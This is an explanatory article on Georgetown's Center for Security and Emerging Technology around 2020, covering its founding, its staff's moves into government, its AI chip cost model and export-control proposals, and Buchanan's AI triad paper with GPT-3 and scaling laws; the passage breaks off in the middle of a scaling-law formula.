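# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020: AI chips, the AI triad and Chinese talent programs

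## How CSET was founded and how its leaders moved to the White House

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. It opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant to study how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. In 2020 its researchers published reports on specialized AI chips, a paper that explained machine learning to policymakers in terms of three inputs, and a catalogue of the Chinese programs that recruit scientists. In early 2021 CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, took a job in the White House, and several colleagues also went into government.

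Developers build modern AI systems through training, in which a program works through large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers as it goes, until its outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available, and getting more of it takes more chips, better chips or more time. An export control is a legal rule that forbids selling certain goods abroad or requires a government license to do so. If training needs a great deal of compute, and compute needs chips that few companies can make, a government with authority over those companies' sales can use export controls to gain some influence over who can train advanced systems.

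### The founding grant

Georgetown announced the center on February 28, 2019, under the headline *Largest U.S. center on artificial intelligence policy comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded the center. It explained its reasons on a grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication.

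The foundation expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent if research kept up its pace. Big funding decisions or new regulations could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for good advice over the long run, and its page on the grant doesn't commit CSET to any particular policy. The foundation called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" framework, which accepts a high risk of failure on individual grants for the chance of a few large successes. The $55 million, spread over five years, was large by the foundation's standards, partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

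Open Philanthropy also thought that the national security and foreign policy officials it hoped CSET would advise were often too focused on technological superiority. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, who argued that being ahead does not make a country secure, since a lead prevents neither accidents nor "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that cannot be found in any one of its parts. Danzig's example was the First World War, as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. The foundation's examples for AI were arms races and the temptation to strike first with a weapon one might otherwise lose. It wrote that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse, and it funded CSET partly to help officials take them seriously.

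Much of the case rested on Matheny, an economist by training who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in off-the-record conversations with people in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and sympathetic to its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

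His founding team came largely from government and research:

- Dewey Murdick, director of data science, had held senior analytics posts at the Department of Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and had been a program manager at IARPA.
- William Hannas, lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material.
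- Helen Toner, director of strategy and plans, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself and then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI for an Oxford research center.
- Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow, taught at Georgetown and wrote about cybersecurity and statecraft.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that useful advice might not be possible yet because advanced AI was so poorly understood. It also saw a risk that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and bringing on regulation too early, although it believed that the center shared its caution. The foundation wrote that if Matheny left, it would "need to reconsider" its support for CSET and its alignment with the center's plans, and he did leave a little over two years later.

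### How CSET worked, and what it published in 2020

Matheny seems to have designed the center to meet a need he had in his previous job. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled making high-stakes decisions about technology with less data and analysis than he would have liked, often because time was short or he couldn't reach the right expert. CSET was to supply that analysis to his former colleagues. It planned to focus on AI for its first two years because officials' demand for advice had grown much faster than think tanks' ability to provide it. Its offices were to be next to the Capitol, close to the lawmakers it wanted to brief.

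CSET's analysts compared countries' AI capabilities by measuring investment, publications, data and hardware, and they worked with large datasets on patents and the workforce. Staff with foreign-language skills, including Hannas, read Chinese sources directly. Others had worked in industry and knew the technology. CSET presented its results in reports with practical policy options, briefings for officials and testimony to Congress.

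The funding also helped. Murdick has argued that CSET's model is unusual among think tanks because researchers can choose the most important topics without owing a funder short-term deliverables on each project. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, or about four a month, according to its own figures. Murdick told The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, that more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on the reports as research assistants.

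CSET's main report on AI chips, which research fellow Saif Khan co-wrote, appeared in April 2020. Khan had a background in physics and patent law. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power, and in August CSET published his paper on the "AI triad", his name for algorithms, data and compute. Late in the year the center released its tracker of Chinese talent programs, the party and state schemes that offer researchers money or posts to work for Chinese goals. Matheny, meanwhile, testified to the House Budget Committee on AI and the workforce, and joined Senators Rob Portman and Dick Durbin in arguing that Congress had to keep functioning when its members could not meet in person. CSET's *Jason Matheny* lists both.

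In her letter for CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner called the chip paper "seminal" and noted that it appeared a year before semiconductor shortages reached the front pages. CSET was praising its own work, and the paper addressed a different problem from the shortages. But she is right about the timing, and few people in Washington were writing about AI chips in such detail in the spring of 2020.

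The emphasis on compute also differed somewhat from what Matheny had said at the launch. He told Georgetown then that he worried about how brittle AI systems were, since anyone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He thought they were less likely to lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, than to "digital Flubber". Buchanan dates his change of mind to between 2018 and 2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he credited the scaling laws, the finding that AI performance improves predictably as developers use more compute. For him the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on the subject by Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, was further evidence that large investments in compute improved AI performance.

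### From Georgetown to the White House

While he ran CSET, Matheny was also a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI policy. CSET later listed the commission among the institutions that had cited its research. The citation is evidence that the work reached influential people, but it is weaker evidence of outside influence than it looks, because CSET's director was one of the commissioners.

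The Biden-Harris transition announced the first move on January 8, 2021, before the new president took office. Its *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021) listed appointments to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy across agencies. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became senior director for technology and national security. By mid-February, The Wall Street Journal's *In Biden World, Economic Policy Is National Security Policy* (2021) had reported that he would assess how competitive the United States was in emerging technology.

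That same January, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET, with Matheny still named as its leader. In early March the AI commission recommended changes to national policy. On March 8, CSET announced on Twitter that Matheny was joining the administration, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* reported. He took three posts at once:

- deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security;
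- coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC;
- deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office.

FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, noted that Matheny would help oversee changes that his own commission had just recommended. Murdick became CSET's interim director.

CSET's *Partnerships, leadership in linchpin technologies are key to maintaining the U.S. edge* summarizes the testimony Khan gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee while he was still a research fellow. He said that American advantages over China might not last and that semiconductors and AI deserved special attention. He then also joined the NSC, as a director for technology and national security, while holding a visiting professorship at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security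 research. Later he advised the Secretary of Commerce, whose department administers export controls on chips.

Buchanan went on leave from Georgetown to become an assistant director of OSTP, according to the author's note on the Abbey's bookshop page for *The New Fire*, which he wrote with Andrew Imbrie. Imbrie, a CSET senior fellow, had also gone on leave, to the State Department. Buchanan stayed in the White House for all four years of the Biden presidency. His other titles included director for technology and national security at the NSC and White House special advisor for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

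In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan described a small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important: Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. CSET had employed at least three of the five. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls into place, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Buchanan gave much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, who listened to the group while COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the attention.

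Buchanan said that his view on these controls had always been "maximalist" and that he would have liked to do more, faster. According to its 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought Washington was too fixed on staying ahead, yet Buchanan, a member of the founding team, went on to press for the largest lead he could get. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Buchanan also said that a lead in compute only gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". But he mainly wanted to use that time to get AI into the work of the military and the intelligence agencies, whereas Danzig was worried about accidents and arms races.

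### Money and leadership after Matheny

Open Philanthropy had promised to reconsider its funding if Matheny left. In August 2021, five months after his appointment became public, it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. Its short description of that grant does not mention his departure, so any reconsideration happened privately and evidently ended in CSET's favor. Murdick, by then the permanent director, told The Hoya that the first grant had been a risk and that the new money was "validation".

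The three grants add up to $101.92 million, but some published figures differ. CSET's press release put the August 2021 increase at $42 million, and The Hoya repeated that figure. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which equals the original $55 million plus $42 million, without the $8 million in between. CSET had other donors, including the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, but Open Philanthropy was by far the largest.

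Matheny spent a little over a year in the White House. In June 2022, RAND (2022) announced that he would become president and chief executive of the research institution on July 5, and RAND (2026) still listed him in that post in April 2026. Murdick led CSET until September 2, 2025, when CSET made Toner interim executive director. CSET's *Our Team* now lists her as executive director and Hannas as lead analyst, the post he took in 2019. Of the others who went into government, Buchanan now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and Khan is a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Chhabra, who led the development of US policy on export controls according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, is head of national security policy at Anthropic.

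### The conflict-of-interest dispute

These moves have drawn an accusation about the use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people with specialized skills from universities and think tanks. The home institution typically keeps paying them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about AI staff who had come in this way. He said there were reasonable concerns that they were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Cruz also argued that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to hold back competitors. He named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with his wife, Cari Tuna, is Open Philanthropy's main funder.

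In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan into the White House, where he worked on AI policy. The Examiner also drew a connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan helped design the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

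Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that he took direction only from the president and his senior aides. He said the Act exists to get academics with technical knowledge into public service, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

The documents show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his White House work. He had argued in print for a focus on computing power in the summer of 2020, and CSET's chip report came out even earlier. Anthropic first raised money in 2021, so these people did not come to favor chip controls out of a wish to protect an investment in the company.

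The Examiner concedes that a broader worry is more plausible: donors tend to back people who already agree with them, and the donors' preferences then carry extra weight in government. The 2019 grant page supports this, since Open Philanthropy wrote that it chose Matheny in part because he shared its outlook. Chhabra's later job at Anthropic will not reassure anyone who thinks these people are too closely connected, although he took it after four years in government. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

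## The AI chip reports of April 2020

CSET argued for controlling AI through hardware in a few papers published between December 2019 and April 2020. The longest is *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann. In the summary on CSET's website, they reasoned that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export controls, leaving chips as the target. Khan had already sketched a policy in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). He and his colleague Carrick Flynn developed it into a proposal, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which CSET produced with the Brookings Institution.

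### Why general-purpose chips fell behind

A chip calculates with tiny switches called transistors. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a transistor size in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip. From the 1960s until the 2010s, engineers doubled the number per chip roughly every two years, a trend called Moore's Law. While the trend lasted, few companies had much reason to design a chip for one kind of work, because the central processing unit (CPU), which can run any program, would soon be much faster anyway, and its makers could spread their costs over enormous sales.

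Khan and Mann argued that this advantage was disappearing. Transistors had become so small that shrinking them further was extremely hard, and costs were rising faster than sales. The Chinese technology site 雷锋网 highlighted the report's growth rates in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). The cost of manufacturing equipment was growing 11% a year and the cost of designing a chip 24%, while the semiconductor market grew 7%. Many companies gave up on making chips with smaller transistors. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers with current or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, but only 26 at 45 nm or below and three at 5 nm.

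With CPUs improving more slowly and demand for AI growing, specialized chips became worth their design cost. Training a neural network consists largely of simple, predictable calculations that don't depend on one another's results. CSET's summary lists four ways in which AI chips exploit this:

- They do a great many calculations in parallel, where a CPU works mostly in sequence.
- They use low-precision numbers, rounding more coarsely than a CPU would. Neural networks tolerate this, and each calculation then needs fewer transistors.
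- They get data out of memory faster, for example by storing a whole AI algorithm on the chip.
- Programmers write for them in dedicated languages that translate AI code efficiently into instructions for the chip.

The memory example is the most outdated. The largest models are now far too big for one chip, so developers split them across many chips, each with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

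Khan and Mann counted three kinds of hardware as AI chips. Developers mostly train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first designed to draw images. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that its owner can rearrange after buying it, and in 2020 developers used FPGAs mainly for inference, which means running a trained model. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed for a particular job, either training or inference.

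For AI work, these chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. Khan and Mann equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU progress. CPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.6 years, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

### What a chip costs to make and run

Khan and Mann also had to show that AI chips need the newest factories, so they built a cost model of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC prints chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. It has never confirmed its wafer prices, so Khan and Mann inferred them from the company's accounts.

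At 5 nm, TSMC had to invest $16,746 for each wafer it could process in a year. Khan and Mann assumed that this capital loses 25.29% of its value annually, or $4,235. Depreciation equaled 24.93% of TSMC's revenue between 2004 and 2018, so they divided $4,235 by 0.2493 to get a price of $16,988 per wafer. The same method gave $9,346 at 7 nm, where the equipment had already lost some of its value.

They then compared the cost of the same chip at each transistor size, using an imaginary GPU with 90.7 billion transistors. At 5 nm, it would measure 610 square millimeters, the same as Nvidia's P100. The P100 is a 16 nm chip with 15.3 billion transistors, so at 16 nm the imaginary GPU would need about as much silicon as six P100s. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduced the prices below. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips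 per wafer.

| Transistor size | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer costs 82% more than a 7 nm wafer but holds 78% more chips, so the price per chip hardly changes. Design adds $108 to the cost of each 5 nm chip, and assembly, testing and packaging add $80, bringing the chip's total cost to $426.

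In the model, making the chip and running it for three years costs about $1,000 at 5 nm, $2,400 at 16 nm and $33,000 at 90 nm. Electricity accounts for most of the gap between 5 nm and 90 nm. The purchase price alone is only 39% higher at 16 nm than at 5 nm, a difference a buyer could accept. Only very old technology is therefore prohibitively expensive, and a country with 16 nm factories would be at a much smaller disadvantage than one limited to 90 nm.

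*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a short brief for policymakers, condensed all this into one range. Chips from state-of-the-art factories (defined as 16 nm or below) were at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old technology. AI-specific designs were another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary chips. Multiplying the two gives a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

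That range compares a new AI chip with an old CPU, which no serious AI developer would have chosen. A country without modern fabs can still get much of the gain from specialization by designing AI chips for the fabs it has. Controls on manufacturing equipment mainly threaten the tenfold gain from modern fabs.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells rival cost models, criticized the wafer prices in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020). He objected that Khan and Mann had applied the same cost and profit ratios to every generation. He also pointed out that TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, so even a new 5 nm line depreciates by less than 20% a year. He concluded that the model's 90 nm prices were too low and its 5 nm prices too high, though not by an order of magnitude. Correcting both errors would make new chips look even better compared with old ones, so his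 criticism weakens the individual price estimates more than the overall argument.

The model's emphasis on electricity is harder to defend, because it uses what a chip designer pays to have a chip made, and AI developers pay Nvidia far more than that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts energy at only 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost of training a leading model, on average, with 44% going to AI chips and the rest to other server parts and networking. Buyers who can get new chips still have good reason to prefer them. The research group Epoch AI found in *chip performance per dollar* that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in just under six years. But a government that can't buy new chips and doesn't mind large power bills could rely on older ones more easily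 than the 2020 model suggests.

### The proposal to restrict equipment

Khan and Flynn wanted to target the machines that make chips. Manufacturing equipment accounts for as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90% of the equipment market, while Chinese companies had about 2%.

The most important machines are for lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Khan had called them the main chokepoint in December 2019. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for mass production at 5 nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and they cost more than $100 million each. Chips between 45 nm and 7 nm need an older technique, immersion lithography, and the only suppliers were ASML and Nikon of Japan. Khan preferred not to extend controls above 65 nm because a Chinese company, SMEE, was already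 developing 90 nm tools. Controls at 90 nm would have sent customers to SMEE, and 90 nm chips were too slow for advanced AI.

The United States and its allies already required export licenses for lithography tools at 45 nm and below, but they usually granted them. Khan and Flynn proposed denying those licenses, along with licenses for other machines whose production the three countries dominated. Suppliers would also stop repairing what they had already sold, so China's existing equipment would gradually wear out. Fujian Jinhua was a precedent. The Chinese chipmaker was starting up a $6 billion fab when the United States restricted exports to it in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers pulled out their staff, and the company halted operations.

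Khan and Flynn calculated that Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for quality, which they measured by the number of transistors produced, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The 0.2% is what remains after subtracting all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below, which assumes that the controls work completely. The figure also excludes foreign-owned fabs in China. If those could still import equipment, the quality-adjusted share of all fabs on Chinese soil would fall only from 6.1% to 3.3%.

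Khan and Flynn wrote that democracies should keep exporting chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes" but refuse them to its military and surveillance apparatus. If Chinese companies could buy good foreign chips, they would have less reason to buy from Chinese fabs. Khan and Flynn thought that broader controls on chips might be unwise until the equipment controls had shrunk China's own capacity. China would then depend on imports, and democracies could attach conditions to them.

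### The objections in 2020

Khan had listed several drawbacks himself. Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, got 30% of its revenue from China, and Nikon got 28%. Khan and Flynn argued that the world would want the same number of chips wherever companies made them, so fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would eventually buy the machines that China could not. They quoted ASML's chief executive, who had said much the same after losing a Chinese sale. But they accepted that suppliers would lose money in the short run, and suggested that the allies make up for it with joint research.

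The plan also depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Khan and Flynn were encouraged by the Dutch government's recent decision not to renew ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China. If the Netherlands refused to go further, Khan proposed that the United States and Japan restrict other equipment they dominated, such as etching tools. He left two other risks to a later report. Equipment makers might move operations to countries without controls, as American satellite companies had done, and China might retaliate.

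The most serious objection was that controls would push China to build its own equipment. Khan and Flynn thought the effort would fail for the foreseeable future because of central planning, the complexity of the machines, the incumbents' head start and a shortage of experienced engineers. The controls would also make it illegal for American, Dutch and Japanese experts to help. Khan and Flynn noted that China's national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017. That figure is weak evidence, because a country that can import what it needs has little reason to spend heavily on replacements, and the controls would change that. Their doubts about state planning have better support in IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, which describes a fund that has suffered to some extent from corruption and waste.

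Khan thought that the United States and its allies, acting together, could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for ten years or more. But he had conceded in a footnote to the 2019 brief that it was unclear how fast China could acquire the missing know-how if it really tried.

### The October 2022 controls

The rules that the Biden administration issued on October 7, 2022 were meant to limit China's ability to buy or produce certain advanced AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. They did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through cloud services.

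The equipment rules were much narrower than the 2020 proposal. They targeted Chinese fabs making processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, rather than 45 nm and below, and the Dutch and Japanese governments added their own restrictions only in 2023. The chip rules went well beyond what Khan and Flynn had recommended, because the administration also restricted sales to commercial buyers and did so before equipment controls had had time to work.

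Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and others had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, but that getting the government to act took far longer. He recalled a colleague saying in a meeting that Professor Buchanan had the theory, but that they were now doing practice. The administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and Buchanan maintains that the controls made sense whether or not people expected very powerful AI.

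He would change three things. On equipment, he said the United States could have used a more aggressive option, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It could then have imposed something close to a blanket ban without negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began, and that Washington might restrict one fab but not the one across the street.

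Buchanan would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. Epoch AI now lists it with TSMC's fabs and ASML's EUV machines as a main chokepoint in the supply of AI chips, but Khan and Flynn did not name it as a target in 2020.

Finally, Buchanan wishes the administration had defined advanced chips from the start by their performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. The 2022 definition depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections and kept selling to China. The administration switched to performance density in 2023, and Nvidia adapted again. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for China made up around 15% of its sales in the periods when it could legally export them, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025.

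### China's chip industry since 2020

In 2020 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make a small number of 14 nm chips. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. In late 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had used a still more advanced process to make a chip in a Huawei phone, although TSMC's 5 nm chips remained denser.

SMIC passed Khan's 16 nm threshold and kept going, so his forecast of a decade is hard to defend as a description of what happened. But the forecast depended on concerted action by the allies, and they never took the steps he described. SMIC reached 7 nm with imported immersion lithography machines, the kind that he and Flynn wanted to deny it. Their narrower forecast, that a ban on EUV would keep Chinese fabs from getting past 7 nm, held for several years and now looks slightly too confident.

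The forecast about Chinese lithography has held up better so far. Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive industry within ten years, a period that runs to the end of 2029. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype is a long way from a machine that a fab can run day and night, but China has got further than the 2020 papers suggested it would.

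China's main problem is now getting enough chips. In the 2020 model, a 7 nm chip costs about the same to make as a 5 nm chip. The 5 nm process uses 30% less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*, but a country with plenty of electricity can tolerate the higher power use of 7 nm chips. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named a shortage of chips as the greatest bottleneck in their AI work. IFP estimated that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity.

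Huawei has still found customers. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Khan and Flynn warned of this kind of substitution when they advised against cutting off chip sales too early. However, Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before 2022.

The United States has meanwhile loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In 2025 the Trump administration approved limited exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That December the president said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Sales of the newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

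Khan's position has moved the other way. He coauthored IFP's October 2025 paper, which credits the controls with preserving the American lead. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), he and his colleagues examined the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to export. It would have half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price, so a Chinese buyer could get roughly the same capability by buying twice as many. A separate IFP analysis found that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending partly on Chinese demand. Those exports could also leave fewer chips for American buyers, because the H200 and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity. By May 2026 that capacity was scarce enough that CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough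 Chips* (2026) called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.

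## The AI Triad paper of August 2020

Khan and his colleagues had settled on chips as the part of AI that governments could control. Buchanan's paper for CSET, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), addresses the more basic question of what goes into AI. It begins with a one-sentence summary: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

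Buchanan acknowledged in the CSET paper that computer scientists had long divided machine learning into the triad's three inputs. His contribution was to apply the division to policy. He worried that officials who didn't understand AI would miss what it could do for them, or believe the hype and overlook its flaws.

### The three inputs

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows. In the expert systems of earlier decades, programmers wrote human knowledge into the procedure by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on what grandmasters had told its developers. In machine learning, developers write a procedure for learning instead. There are three main kinds:

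- In supervised learning, the system gets examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and adjusts itself until it can label new ones.
- In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the system looks for patterns, for instance by grouping customers who buy similar things.
- In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score and changes its behavior to raise the score. Developers have trained programs to play Go this way.

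Modern systems mostly learn using neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. The finished network may work very well, but no person wrote its parameters, and it is hard to tell from billions of them why the network gave a particular answer. Buchanan counted this opacity among AI's structural flaws.

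Bias, another flaw on his list, comes largely from the data. A system can't learn what is absent from its data, so a face recognition program trained on few dark-skinned faces will make more mistakes with them. Data also records past human decisions. If a company has favored men when hiring, a program trained on its hiring records will probably favor them too, even if it is given more records of the same kind.

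Buchanan's discussion of compute drew on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had outperformed methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. OpenAI had found that the compute behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018.

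### The GPT-3 example

Buchanan used GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, to show how the inputs combine. In his account, engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540GB. They devised "a clever algorithm" with 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, then ran it for days on high-performance computers. The result "wrote some text that 88 percent of readers thought was convincingly human".

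Most of this matches what Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported about their own system in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They give 570GB rather than 540GB for the filtered web text, and they added books, Wikipedia and other pages to it. But the algorithm was mostly old. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, with over 100 times as many parameters. Its advance came mainly from scale, so compute mattered more in Buchanan's example than his even-handed description suggests.

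He also understated the compute when he wrote of "quadrillions of calculations". Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is about 3 × 10²³ calculations. That would take 3,640 days at a quadrillion calculations per second, or several thousand years on a standard laptop.

The 88% figure is the most misleading because it is based on a few dozen people's judgments of one article. OpenAI's researchers gave people a quiz of short news articles, half written by humans and half by a model, and asked them to judge which were which. About 70 people took the quiz with GPT-3's articles, and half of them saw the machine-written version of any given article. The 88% refers to the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12% of the readers who gave an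 opinion correctly attributed to a machine.

Across all the articles, readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model. The 52% average would have been better evidence for Buchanan than the 88%, because it shows that readers could hardly tell GPT-3's articles from human ones.

### What each input means for policy

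A government influences each input in a different way. Algorithms come from skilled researchers, so the main tools are visas and education, and China competes for the same people with its recruitment schemes. Governments can regulate what data companies and agencies may collect and who gets access to it. They can influence compute through chip policy, including export controls and support for domestic industry.

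A state's priorities therefore depend on which input matters most. Many people in 2020 thought it was data. *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, a RAND commentary from October 2020, argued that data had replaced elite researchers and faster computers as the key to using AI well. Chinese experts believed that their country's large population and lax privacy rules gave it a lasting advantage. If they were right, limits on chip sales would target the wrong input, and the United States would do better to pool data with its allies. CSET's *Messier than Oil* questioned whether a large stock of raw data gives China a meaningful military advantage.

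In the triad paper, Buchanan did not say which part of the triad mattered most, and he warned that chip controls could backfire. He was much less neutral in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay he wrote for a wider audience in Foreign Affairs that summer. He argued there that policymakers paid enormous attention to data and algorithms, at which China did well, and treated compute as "a boring commodity". The growth in compute that OpenAI had measured reached a factor of 300,000 by 2018. If a phone battery that lasted one day in 2012 had improved as much, it would have lasted over 800 years.

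Chips were also where the United States and its allies were strongest. According to the full essay, which Al Majalla reprinted, China still imported 84% of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China. Buchanan proposed increasing research funding and restricting exports of certain chips or the machines that make them.

He still warned that without Western competition, Chinese chipmakers might grow stronger in the long run, so, like Khan and Flynn, he preferred restrictions on manufacturing equipment. He also wanted academic researchers to get affordable compute, since few if any of them could have paid to train GPT-3.

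### The scaling laws

Looking back on ChinaTalk, Buchanan said that he arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses about compute that he believed but "couldn't prove to anyone". The scaling-law paper that had helped to persuade him was by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When neither data nor model size held it back, the loss followed a simple formula:

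L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

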